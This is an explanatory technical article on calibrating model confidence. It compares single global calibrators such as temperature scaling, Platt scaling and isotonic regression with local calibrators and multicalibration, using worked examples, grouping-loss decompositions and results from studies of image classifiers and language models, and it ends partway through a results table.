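# Global and local calibrators: can one calibration curve fit every input?

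## Confidence, calibration and the single shared calibrator

A model that names the animal in a photograph or answers a trivia question can also report its confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance that its answer is right. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, and many models are not. Engineers usually correct this with a calibrator, a function fitted after training that turns raw confidence into a corrected probability. They normally fit one global calibrator and apply it to every input, which assumes that answers with the same raw confidence need the same correction, whatever the question was about. Local calibrators let the correction depend on the input as well as the raw confidence, but they need more labelled data and computing time.

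Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

Calibration means that, of all the answers given with confidence p, a share p is right. For example, if it rains on 70 of the 100 days for which a forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain, the forecaster is calibrated at 70%. If it rains on only 50 of them, the forecaster is overconfident at that level. Calibration is a property of the whole collection of days, so no single day can confirm or refute it.

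### Measuring miscalibration

In a finite sample, hardly any two answers share exactly the same confidence, so measuring calibration requires grouping them. A reliability diagram sorts answers into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie along the diagonal. The model is overconfident where points fall below the diagonal and underconfident where they fall above it. The diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal looks equally bad whether its bin holds a few answers or many.

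Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number and puts the bin sizes back in. Take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, weight it by the bin's share of all answers, and add up. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, and every answer in a bin has the same confidence:

| Bin | Answers | Confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 20 | 0.20 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
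| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.60 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 50 | 0.95 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

ECE = 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.15 = 0.125.

The result depends on where the bin edges fall. Errors inside a bin can also cancel, which Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) list among the known weaknesses of ECE in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*. If half the answers in the top bin had confidence 0.70 and half had 0.90, and both halves were right 80% of the time, the bin would show no gap.

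A worse problem, which no choice of bins fixes, is that a model can have an ECE of zero even when its stated confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to double-check. The model above was right 61 times out of 100. If it gave the same answers but stated 0.61 every time, all 100 answers would fall into one bin, and both the gap and the ECE would be zero. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark of calibration methods, describes a constant prediction of this sort as the easiest way to calibrate any classifier.

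Two other scores catch the trick because they grade each answer separately. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. An answer with confidence 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the Brier total if it is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong; for NLL the figures are 0.05 and 3.00. Here are three sets of confidences for the same 100 answers:

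| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.20, 0.60, 0.95) | 0.125 | 0.213 | 0.662 |
| Always 0.61 | 0 | 0.238 | 0.669 |
| Corrected (0.30, 0.50, 0.80) | 0 | 0.197 | 0.580 |

ECE cannot separate the last two rows. The Brier score and NLL both put the constant last, behind even the miscalibrated original.

Neither score measures calibration alone. *Probability calibration*, a guide for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, warns that a model can have a lower Brier score despite being worse calibrated, if it is better at telling the cases apart. Comparing global calibrators on the same frozen model removes this ambiguity. As Berta and colleagues explain, a function that uses only the model's output cannot add information about which answers are right, so any fall in the expected Brier score must come from better calibration. A local calibrator also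 uses information about the input, so its gains can come both from better calibration and from telling the cases apart better.

### Four global calibrators

All four standard methods need a calibration set of labelled examples that the model did not train on. A model does better on its training data than on new data, so a calibrator fitted to the training data would push probabilities too close to 0 and 1.

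Three of the four act on a single number per answer. Temperature scaling acts earlier, on the logits, which are the raw scores a classifier converts into probabilities. Each class has one logit, which can be of any size or sign. The softmax function converts the logits by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so class k gets probability exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). For example, if the logits for cat, dog and fox are 4, 2 and 1, their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The model then answers "cat" with confidence 0.84. When there are only two outcomes, a single logit s is enough, and the logistic curve σ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)) replaces softmax.

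Temperature scaling replaces softmax(z) with softmax(z/T), where T is one positive number shared by all classes and all inputs. With T = 2, the logits 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The prediction is still "cat", with confidence 0.63. A temperature below 1 raises the confidence, so T = 0.5 would give 0.98. Fitting is a one-dimensional search for the T that gives the lowest NLL on the calibration set.

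Dividing the logits by the temperature T never changes which class comes first for a given input, so accuracy doesn't change. It also preserves the ranking of answers from most to least confident when there are two classes, but may not when there are three or more. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give an example in which one input has logits (−2, −3, −3) and another has (0, −0.1, −3). At T = 1 their confidences are 0.576 and 0.512, but at T = 3 they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the order reverses. This happens because the first input has two lower-ranked classes that both gain probability as T rises, whereas the second has only one close competitor, whose probability was already almost equal to the top class's.

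Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999 for an older family of classifiers, maps a score s to σ(ws + b). The fit again chooses the slope w and intercept b to minimise NLL on the calibration set. If s is a logit and b is zero, this is two-class temperature scaling with T = 1/w. The intercept matters because temperature alone always leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged, so it cannot correct a model that is right only 30% of the time when it assigns a probability of 0.5. Platt scaling keeps the order of answers if w is positive and reverses it if w is negative.

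Histogram binning assumes no curve. It divides the range of confidence into M bins, often ten, and replaces every confidence in a bin with the accuracy of the calibration examples that fell there, so it fits M numbers. The corrected row in the table above uses histogram binning with three bins. All answers in a bin get the same confidence, and if a higher bin has lower accuracy by chance, its answers end up ranked below those in the lower bin. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) found that histogram binning lowered AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, while isotonic regression did best.

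Isotonic regression also fits steps, but their number and positions depend on the data. It picks the step function that never decreases and has the smallest squared error on the calibration set. For example, if five calibration answers in order of rising confidence have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the second and third outcomes are in the wrong order, so the algorithm pools them at their average and the fitted values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The number of steps is limited only by the size of the calibration set. Isotonic regression can create ties but never reverses the order of two answers. It also overfits easily. In this example, it assigned probabilities of 0 and 1 at the two ends from only five answers. According to scikit-learn's documentation, it should match or beat Platt scaling once there are more than about 1,000 examples.

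With many classes, practitioners usually fit Platt scaling, histogram binning or isotonic regression once per class and rescale the results so they add up to 1. The number of fitted values then grows with the number of classes, and the top class can change, which cannot happen with temperature scaling.

### How one temperature became the default

A 2005 study by Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana found that neural networks were well calibrated on two-class problems. In 2017, Guo and colleagues showed that this was no longer true. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, an old five-layer network's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but a 110-layer network's confidence was well above its accuracy. They linked the change to larger networks and weaker regularisation (the penalties that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely), though they did not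 claim to have shown a cause. In one training run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while NLL on the test data rose, so the network became more accurate but its probabilities got worse.

For the 110-layer network, a single temperature cut ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%, compared with 2.66% for histogram binning and 4.99% for isotonic regression. Matrix scaling, which multiplies the logits by a full matrix and adds an offset, has 10,100 parameters to fit for 100 classes. With 5,000 calibration images it overfitted, and ECE rose to 25.49%. Temperature scaling was usually the best method or close to it, though on photographs of car models histogram binning reached 1.74% and temperature scaling 2.35%. It also took a fraction of a second to fit and did not change accuracy. When the researchers gave each class its own slope, the slopes came out almost equal, and they concluded that miscalibration is "intrinsically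 low dimensional".

That conclusion is the best early argument for a single shared calibrator. But every method in the comparison used only the model's outputs, so the experiment could not detect a correction that depends on details of the picture that those outputs don't capture.

Temperature scaling is still "probably the most widely used" method, according to Berta and colleagues, but it is no longer the best. They compared dozens of calibrators in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data, ranking them by Brier score. Platt scaling on logits and two closely related three-parameter methods ranked highest on two-class problems. On problems with more classes, structured matrix scaling ranked first. It fits as many parameters as ordinary matrix scaling but adds penalties that adapt to the size of the calibration set. Ordinary matrix scaling barely improved on a single temperature,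 so the 2017 results that seemed to prove miscalibration is simple were partly due to a lack of suitable regularisation. Simple methods still did well at 1,000 classes, where a blend of temperature-scaled, original and uniform probabilities ranked first. Isotonic regression and histogram binning made those predictions worse than leaving them uncalibrated.

The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) treats temperature scaling as a strong baseline that requires little extra computation. It adds that a model calibrated on one kind of data can be confidently wrong when the data change.

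### Reading confidence from a language model

The 2026 benchmark covers no language models, for which the choice of raw confidence is less obvious. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a softmax over its vocabulary before each one. One can therefore average the probabilities of the tokens in the final answer or in the entire response. Another method, p(True), is to ask the model whether its answer is true and compare the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False".

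A model can give a wrong answer token a high probability, because after faulty reasoning the wrong final number can be almost certain to come next. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested five open models on three sets of mathematical word problems. On the hardest set, Llama-3.1-8B got 35% right, and its answer-token confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.622. At the same accuracy, 100% confidence in every answer would have given an ECE of 0.65. Averaging confidence over the full response gave a lower ECE than answer-token confidence for every model on every problem set.

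Global calibrators helped a great deal. The fitted temperatures for answer tokens ranged from 1.67 to 4.48, so all of them lowered confidence, and isotonic regression reduced the calibration error of 0.622 to 0.064. As few as 50 labelled examples, far fewer than is usually advised for isotonic regression, gave large improvements, probably because the raw error was so large that even a rough correction removed most of it. In one of the fifteen pairings, the Platt slope for p(True) was negative, at −0.30. The model in that pairing was right 94% of the time, which left few wrong answers to fit a slope on. The curves also transferred poorly between problem sets. For Llama, an isotonic curve fitted on the easier GSM8K problems lowered ECE on the hardest set by 0.209, but one fitted on the hardest set raised ECE on GSM8K by 0.189.

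Instead of using token probabilities, a prompt can ask the model for its best guess and a probability between 0.0 and 1.0 that the guess is correct. For chat models, which are further trained on human preferences, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that this stated number can be better calibrated than token probabilities, although prompting alone does not reliably remove overconfidence. Studies disagree on which source is better. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) found one reason, which is that an answer's token probability depends on the text before it. When they held each answer fixed and changed only that text, average token confidence across five models and four datasets was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The change also switched which source had the lower ECE in 8 of the 20 model-dataset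 combinations.

Some commercial services hide token probabilities, so the easy choice is to use the model's stated confidence. Plaud and colleagues found an alternative for yes-or-no questions on services that let users add a constant to a token's logit. A single call can show whether the hidden probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and one such bit per labelled example is enough to fit a temperature.

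The same calibrators work on a stated number after conversion to a logit, log(p/(1 − p)). With temperature scaling at T = 2, a stated 0.9 becomes 0.75. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) covers language models that label texts for researchers. Platt scaling, fitted on 1,000 examples per dataset, often cut their calibration error from above 0.400 to below 0.030. But every calibrator in the study except temperature scaling tended to squeeze the outputs into a narrow band around the dataset's base rate. A nearly flat curve is the correct fit if the raw confidence barely separates right labels from wrong ones, but it is not much more useful for choosing which labels to check by hand than the model that always states 0.61.

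## Why one curve can be right on average and wrong for each kind of input

The single correction that a global calibrator makes at each score is right for every kind of input only if accuracy at that score is the same for every kind. With s for the score and r for the region (a set of inputs of one kind, such as questions on one subject), the assumption is

P(correct | score = s, region = r) = P(correct | score = s), for every s and every r.

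Regions may still differ in difficulty. A model can do worse on law than on geography, as long as its scores on law are also lower, so that answers with a score of 0.7, for example, are right equally often in both subjects. The assumption only rules out heterogeneity, where the same score is off by different amounts, or in different directions, in different regions.

Suppose a model answers equal numbers of geography and law questions and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. It is right on 90% of the geography questions and 50% of the law questions. Overall it is right 70% of the time, so its ECE is 0, yet its confidence is 0.2 too low for geography and 0.2 too high for law. A global calibrator can only replace 0.7 with some other single number:

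| Stated confidence | ECE over all answers | Gap in geography | Gap in law | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for both | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 for both | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.765 |
| 0.9 for geography, 0.5 for law | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.509 |

For any shared number between 0.5 and 0.9, the gaps between that number and the two subjects' accuracies add up to 0.4, so moving the number only shifts error from one subject to the other. No shared number has a Brier score below 0.21. Using a separate number for each subject lowers the score to 0.17. The difference of 0.04 is the variance between the subjects' accuracies, since each lies 0.2 from the average and 0.2² = 0.04.

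### What the best global calibrator leaves behind

The same calculation works for any model. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, let S be the model's score and let X be the full input. Write C = E[Y | S] for the accuracy among inputs with the same score, and Q = E[Y | X] for the true probability of a right answer given everything in the input. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, split the expected Brier score into three parts:

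E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)].

The first part is miscalibration, which the best possible global calibrator removes completely by replacing S with C. The last part is randomness that no function of the input can remove. The middle part is the error that a global calibrator can't remove but a function of the input could. Because C is the average of Q over all inputs with a given score, the middle part equals E[Var(Q | S)], the average variance of the true probability among inputs that share a score. *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification* (Kull and Flach, 2015) calls it the grouping loss, because the model groups inputs with different true probabilities under one score. NLL splits in the same way. Its middle part measures how much information the input gives about the outcome beyond the score, and in the geography and law example it is 0.611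 − 0.509, or about 0.10.

A small example from Kull and Flach shows all three parts of the loss. A model predicts a probability of 0.9 for four cases and 0.3 for four others. Of the first four, two have a true probability of 1 and two of 0.5, while the last four all have a true probability of 0.5. With the Brier score as defined earlier (theirs sums over both classes and is twice as large), the total loss is 0.25, made up of 0.031 for miscalibration, 0.031 for grouping and 0.188 for randomness. A perfect global calibrator would change 0.9 to 0.75 and 0.3 to 0.5, which removes half of the avoidable loss. The other half comes entirely from the cases at 0.9, because their true probabilities differ, while the global correction is enough for the cases at 0.3.

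Inputs that share a calibrated value C can have different true probabilities that average C. The variance of those probabilities is at most C(1 − C), which is 0.25 at C = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at C = 0.99. Giving these inputs the same value raises the expected Brier score by this variance, so the possible increase is largest when C is near 0.5.

No global calibrator can reduce the grouping loss, because inputs that share a score still share one after the correction. Plaud and colleagues note that two-class temperature scaling never merges different scores, so it leaves the grouping loss unchanged. Histogram binning can increase the loss because it merges different scores.

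Measuring the grouping loss is harder than measuring ECE, because nobody observes Q. In *Beyond Calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) estimate a lower bound by dividing the inputs that share a score into regions and measuring accuracy in each. If answers with confidence 0.7 fall into two equal regions with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8, the grouping loss at that score is at least 0.01. Any variation inside the two regions would add to it. The 0.04 in the geography and law example is a lower bound for the same reason. If 80% of the geography questions are about capitals and the rest are about rivers, the model could answer every capital question and half the river questions correctly and still have 90% accuracy in geography overall. Perez-Lebel and colleagues' estimator found grouping loss in pre-trained image and language networks, most notably on data that differed from the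 training data.

### Opposite errors in real models

*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) reports a case much like the example. Its model, Laya, reads a text and a list of options, such as categories of support ticket, and returns a probability for each option. Khan and Misri tested Laya on 1,065 synthetic items that a language model had written and labelled. On questions with three to five options, its average confidence was 63.3% and its accuracy was 68.7%. On questions with twelve options, they were 94.7% and 72.2%.

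The ECE over all items was 0.073, while the plain average of separate ECEs for four types of question was 0.143. Only part of that difference comes from errors cancelling when the types are pooled. The plain average also gives a type with 25 items as much weight as one with 681, and the errors of the two smallest types were no larger than chance could produce. Weighting the four ECEs by number of items gives about 0.107, so pooling hid roughly a third of the error.

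Fitting a single temperature to all the questions raised the pooled ECE to 0.173 and the Brier score from 0.184 to 0.219, even though NLL fell from 0.694 to 0.660. As a multiplier on the temperatures already built into the model, the shared temperature was 2.43, while the best multiplier was 4.20 for the twelve-option questions and 0.75 for the questions with three to five options. NLL penalizes confident errors heavily, so the overconfident twelve-option questions probably pushed the shared temperature too high for the rest. Fitting a separate temperature for each question type lowered the pooled ECE to 0.039 and the Brier score to 0.169.

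This does not prove that every global calibrator would have failed. The two main question types mostly had different confidences, with 240 of the 270 twelve-option items above 0.8, so a flexible global curve could have lowered the high confidences and raised the middling ones. Khan and Misri fitted flexible curves only within each type. Separate temperatures for each type were not enough either. Among the questions with three to five options, confidence was 0.22 too low on Japanese items and 0.15 too high on Arabic ones, and no single temperature can correct both. The test had only about 27 items per language, so some of the difference between languages is chance.

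*Local Calibration* (Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2021) compared inputs with nearly the same confidence, which more directly tests the assumption that such inputs are equally likely to be classified correctly. The study sorted an image classifier's answers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into 15 bins by confidence. In the best-calibrated bin, average confidence and accuracy differed by 0.0061. For each image in that bin, the study then measured the same gap among similar images in the bin, giving more weight to closer ones. That gap averaged 0.0411. Images on which the classifier was overconfident clustered together, as did those on which it was underconfident, so the errors cancelled across the whole bin but not among similar images. The 0.0411 is probably somewhat inflated, because a small neighbourhood shows a gap by chance even when the model is calibrated.

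### When the mix of inputs changes

A shared value that is right on average depends on how common each kind of input is. Suppose that geography grows from half of the questions to 80%. Accuracy at confidence 0.7 becomes

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82,

so the global calibrator is now 0.12 too low, although the model is exactly as good at each subject as before. The separate values of 0.9 and 0.5 are still right. On the new mix, the shared 0.7 has a Brier score of 0.162 and the separate values have 0.122. The difference is still 0.04, but 0.0144 of it (0.12²) now appears as miscalibration in the pooled data, and refitting the global calibrator would remove that part. The remaining 0.0256 is variance between the subjects.

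Sometimes a forecaster's errors change the mix of inputs. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) simulates a bank that approves loans by predicted credit risk while its customers exploit any mistake. If the bank underestimates the risk of one kind of applicant, those applicants have the most reason to apply. The paper proves that calibration on average limits the losses from decisions based on the forecasts, but the guarantee fails when the distribution of inputs changes.

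Carrying a calibrator from one dataset to another tests the uniformity assumption with whole datasets as the regions. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, did this with four chat models and a collection of multiple-choice questions. They compared temperatures from a general question-answering dataset with temperatures fitted on the multiple-choice questions themselves. The ECEs were:

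| Model | No calibration | Temperature from other data | Temperature from matching data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

The borrowed temperature made calibration worse for two models. For OLMo it worked almost as well as a matching one, so a temperature often fails to transfer, but not always. Jin and colleagues propose retraining the model instead. Retraining reduced Llama's error on the unfamiliar questions to 0.105, compared with 0.251 for the borrowed temperature. That is still nearly five times the error with a matching temperature.

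The lopsided transfer that Ma and colleagues found between sets of mathematical problems has a similar explanation. Llama-3.1-8B's answer-token confidence was close to 1 on both the easier set, GSM8K, and the hardest, GSMHard, but the model was right on 82% of the first and 35% of the second. A curve fitted on GSM8K lowers confidences near 1 to about 0.82, which is still far too high for GSMHard but better than no correction. A curve fitted on GSMHard lowers them towards 0.35, which is much too low for GSM8K. Whether a temperature transferred better than an isotonic curve depended on the model. For Qwen3-4B, moving an isotonic curve from GSMHard to GSM8K raised ECE by 0.242, while moving a temperature lowered it by 0.011. For Llama, moving a temperature in the same direction raised ECE by 0.213, slightly more than moving an isotonic curve did.

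Local calibrators can withstand a change in the mix of inputs only if accuracy at each score stays the same within each region. Khan and Misri checked this by fitting Laya's separate temperatures on six of their seven test sets and applying them to the seventh. The average ECE over question types fell from 0.143 to 0.099, compared with 0.073 when every set contributed to the fit, and ECE rose on two of the seven sets. They also put the text in all capitals, which lowered accuracy on four of the sets from 68% to 50% and raised the average ECE from 0.170 to 0.260. A histogram-binning calibrator fitted on the capitalised text lowered the ECE to 0.116. One fitted on the original text lowered it to 0.169, which is 63% of that reduction.

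### When an average is enough

If the mix of inputs is stable, a global calibrator can make confidence match accuracy on average. Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, fitted calibrators on one half of a dataset and tested them on the other. For an ImageNet classifier, a single temperature reduced ECE on the unseen half from 0.262 to 0.030. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Platt scaling reduced it from 0.183 to 0.090. ECE was also about 0.09 on the half used for fitting, so the remaining error came from a poor fit rather than a failure to generalize. They then used the calibrated confidences to decide which inputs to send from a small model to a larger one, which saved computation with almost no loss of accuracy. Their rule uses the average difference in confidence between the two models over a whole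 bin, so it does not need the right probability for each input.

Some questions are only about averages. Suppose a company wants to estimate how many of 1,000 answers with confidence 0.7 are wrong. In the geography and law example, the right estimate is 300, whichever subject the errors come from.

Even decisions about single answers may be the same with a shared confidence as with separate ones. Perez-Lebel and colleagues construct a calibrated classifier whose score is wrong for every input but always on the same side of the decision threshold as the true probability, so every decision is the best one available. Whether errors matter depends on the threshold. Suppose that accepting a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and checking an answer by hand has a loss of 0.4. Accepting an answer is then better than checking it if the probability that it is correct is above 0.6. With a shared confidence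 of 0.7, the user accepts everything, and the average loss is 0.30. With separate values of 0.9 for geography and 0.5 for law, the user accepts the geography answers and checks the law answers, and the average loss is (0.1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.25. If checking had a loss of 0.6, the threshold would be 0.4 and the user would accept everything in either case. The separate values reduce the loss only when the threshold lies between 0.5 and 0.9.

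The difference was large for Laya. Khan and Misri set a cut-off so that about 10% of the accepted answers would be wrong. With one cut-off on the original confidences, the model could answer only 6.9% of the items, and 13.0% of those answers were wrong. After fitting a temperature for each type, one cut-off let it answer 46.3%, with 10.5% wrong. But keeping the original confidences and setting a separate cut-off for each type worked almost as well, letting the model answer 45.4% with 10.3% wrong. So most of the gain came from treating the types separately, and a user who only needs to accept or reject answers may not need a local calibrator.

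### Why calibration stops short of the single input

Regions can always hide variation, but dividing them until each holds one input would leave too little data to estimate probabilities. Most datasets contain each input only once, and one outcome doesn't reveal a probability. Luo and colleagues can adjust the width of their neighbourhoods from the whole dataset down to a single image. At very small widths, the largest local error on ImageNet was 1, the error that a single confident mistake produces when there are no neighbours to average it with.

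More data of the same kind would not show whether the confidence is right for each question. A model that gives every question a confidence of 0.7 might have a 70% chance of answering each one correctly. Or it might always get 70% of the questions right and always get the other 30% wrong, with nothing about the questions indicating which are which. The confidence is exactly right for every question in the first case and wrong for every question in the second. But as long as no question comes up twice, both cases produce the same kind of data, in which 70% of answers are right and the errors follow no pattern. The Brier score is 0.21 in both, but all of it is randomness in the first case and grouping loss in the second. Because the data can't be used to tell the two cases apart, estimates of grouping loss can only be lower bounds.

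Zhao and colleagues prove a result of this type for forecasts of numerical quantities. It applies to any forecaster that always makes the same forecast for the same input, provided that no single input has a positive probability of occurring. For any test that uses a finite dataset to decide whether the forecaster is calibrated for individual inputs, there is another possible data distribution under which its forecasts are badly off for practically every input and it is at least as likely to pass. No training method can therefore guarantee individual calibration, because the guarantee would itself serve as a test.

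Two approaches get around this result, and both have drawbacks. The first assumes that similar inputs have similar probabilities, but Zhao and colleagues point out that such assumptions are hard to check and become less useful as the number of input features grows. The second, their own, makes the forecast random, so that repeated forecasts for the same input are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and the errors balance out for that input. Averaging the repeated forecasts destroys this property. A forecast can also have the property without being informative, so they train for narrow forecasts as well.

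A local calibrator is therefore still one function shared by many inputs, g(s, r) instead of g(s), and it assumes that all inputs with the same score and region have the same accuracy. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado describe calibration as "relative to an information level". In the example, using the score alone gives a Brier score of 0.21, adding the subject lowers it to 0.17, and also distinguishing questions about capitals from questions about rivers lowers it to 0.15. Extra information can never raise the expected Brier score when the accuracies are exact, but it can when they are estimated from a limited number of labels, because splitting inputs into more regions leaves fewer examples in each.

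Developers choose what a calibrator may condition on. They can name the groups in advance, as in multicalibration, or look for regions in the model's errors, as the miscalibration field does. Either way, the calibrator needs to place a new input in its group or region before anyone knows whether the model's answer is right. Some of the groups that matter most may depend on facts the developer never sees, for example because of privacy, and a calibrator cannot condition on those directly.

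## Groups named in advance: multicalibration

Multicalibration is calibration within every group on a list the developer draws up beforehand, and the groups may overlap. It comes from *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017), a paper about discrimination. A lender's model might give everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that probability equals the community's average repayment rate, the model is calibrated for the community, but the probability is far too low for members who would almost certainly repay. Calibration within the subgroup of reliable borrowers would prevent this, if the lender's data can identify them.

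Let f(X) be the corrected confidence and let Y, as before, be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model is multicalibrated with tolerance α if

|E[Y − f(X) | f(X) = v, X in g]| ≤ α, for every group g on the list and every confidence v.

The original definition exempts up to a fraction α of each group, because some values of v may apply to very few members. If the list has a single group containing every input, multicalibration is ordinary calibration. A weaker condition, multiaccuracy, only requires the average of Y − f(X) over each whole group to be near zero. If every question in a group has a 50% chance of a right answer, stating a probability of 1 for half of them and 0 for the rest satisfies multiaccuracy but not multicalibration.

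### Why one curve per group is not enough

If no two groups overlap, the developer can fit a separate curve for each, but overlapping groups need another method. In the geography and law example, every answer has a confidence of 0.7, but accuracy is 90% in geography and 50% in law. Suppose that half of the questions in each subject are long, that length doesn't affect accuracy, and that the developer lists law questions and long questions as its groups.

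A curve fitted on law questions lowers a confidence of 0.7 to 0.5. A curve fitted on long questions leaves 0.7 unchanged, because 70% of the answers to long questions are right. The two curves give different values for long law questions, and neither value calibrates both groups. If those questions keep 0.7, only half of the law answers at that confidence are right. If they get 0.5, the only long questions left at 0.7 are about geography, and 90% of those answers are right.

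Fitting one curve for each combination of groups would remove the conflict. But 20 overlapping groups can form more than a million combinations, and most would have few or no labelled examples.

### The algorithm

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues correct one set of inputs at a time:

1. Divide the range of confidence into narrow intervals.
2. For each group and each interval, average Y − f(X) over the calibration examples that fall in both, skipping sets that are too small.
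3. If an average is further from zero than the tolerance, add it to every confidence in that set.
4. Repeat until no average is too large.

In the example, the average is −0.2 for law questions at 0.7 and zero for long questions at 0.7, so the first round lowers all law questions to 0.5. That leaves only geography among the long questions at 0.7, where the average is now +0.2, and the second round raises them to 0.9. Each kind of question below makes up a quarter of the total:

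| Questions | Right | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short geography | 90% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Long geography | 90% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Short law | 50% | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Long law | 50% | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Brier score, all questions | | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

Both groups are now calibrated at every confidence, so the algorithm stops. Confidence on short geography questions is still 0.2 too low because these questions belong to neither group. Adding "all questions" to the list would trigger a third round that raises their confidence to 0.9 and brings the Brier score to 0.17.

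A new question has no label, so the calibrator has to reapply the shifts it learned. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes the usual method of saving every shift in a list and applying them in order to each new prediction.

The algorithm must stop because every shift lowers the Brier score. Suppose a set holds a share q of all inputs and its average Y − f(X) is d. Adding d to the confidences changes each squared error from (Y − f(X))² to (Y − f(X) − d)², which lowers it by 2d(Y − f(X)) − d². The average fall over the set is 2d² − d² = d², so the overall Brier score falls by qd². In the first round above, it falls by 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. If the algorithm only shifts sets with a share of at least β and an average more than α from 0, each shift lowers the score by more than βα². The score starts at 1 or less and cannot go below 0, so there are fewer than 1/(βα²) shifts. With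 α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the limit is 10,000. The same argument works with a different constant when the averages are estimated from a sample.

This limit does not depend on the number of groups, although the time each search takes is proportional to it. The number of labels that guarantees success grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it grows steeply as the tolerance shrinks. In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' bound, halving the tolerance α multiplies the number of labels by about 45, and halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by about 2.8. One reason so many labels are needed is that the sets in later rounds depend on earlier shifts, so the algorithm can overfit by checking the same examples repeatedly. Their algorithm limits this overfitting by adding carefully chosen noise to the averages.

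### When ordinary training is enough

The stopping argument also suggests that the algorithm may be unnecessary. If a group has a large average error, shifting the model's predictions for that group would lower the Brier score, and training already lowers a similar loss. A model that no such shift could improve is already multicalibrated. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) develops this idea into a theorem, but its proof assumes an idealised form of training.

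In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) tested multicalibration in practice on five tabular datasets (covering income, bank marketing, credit default, mortgages and medical visits), two text datasets and two image datasets. All were two-class problems, so the models predicted the probability of an outcome such as default. For each dataset they named 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as "Black women" or "married, age over 60", each with more than 0.5% of the data. They ran multicalibration more than 45,000 times, using the original algorithm and a newer family of algorithms that treats the problem as a two-player game. They took the calibration data from the training data, so a larger calibration set left less data for training.

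Their main measure is the calibration error of the worst group, using a smoothed version of ECE that needs no bins. On the medical data, with about 11,000 people, the results were:

| Model | No calibrator | Isotonic regression | Original algorithm | Game-based algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 | 0.076 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.104 | 0.101 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.104 | 0.090 |
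| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.155 |

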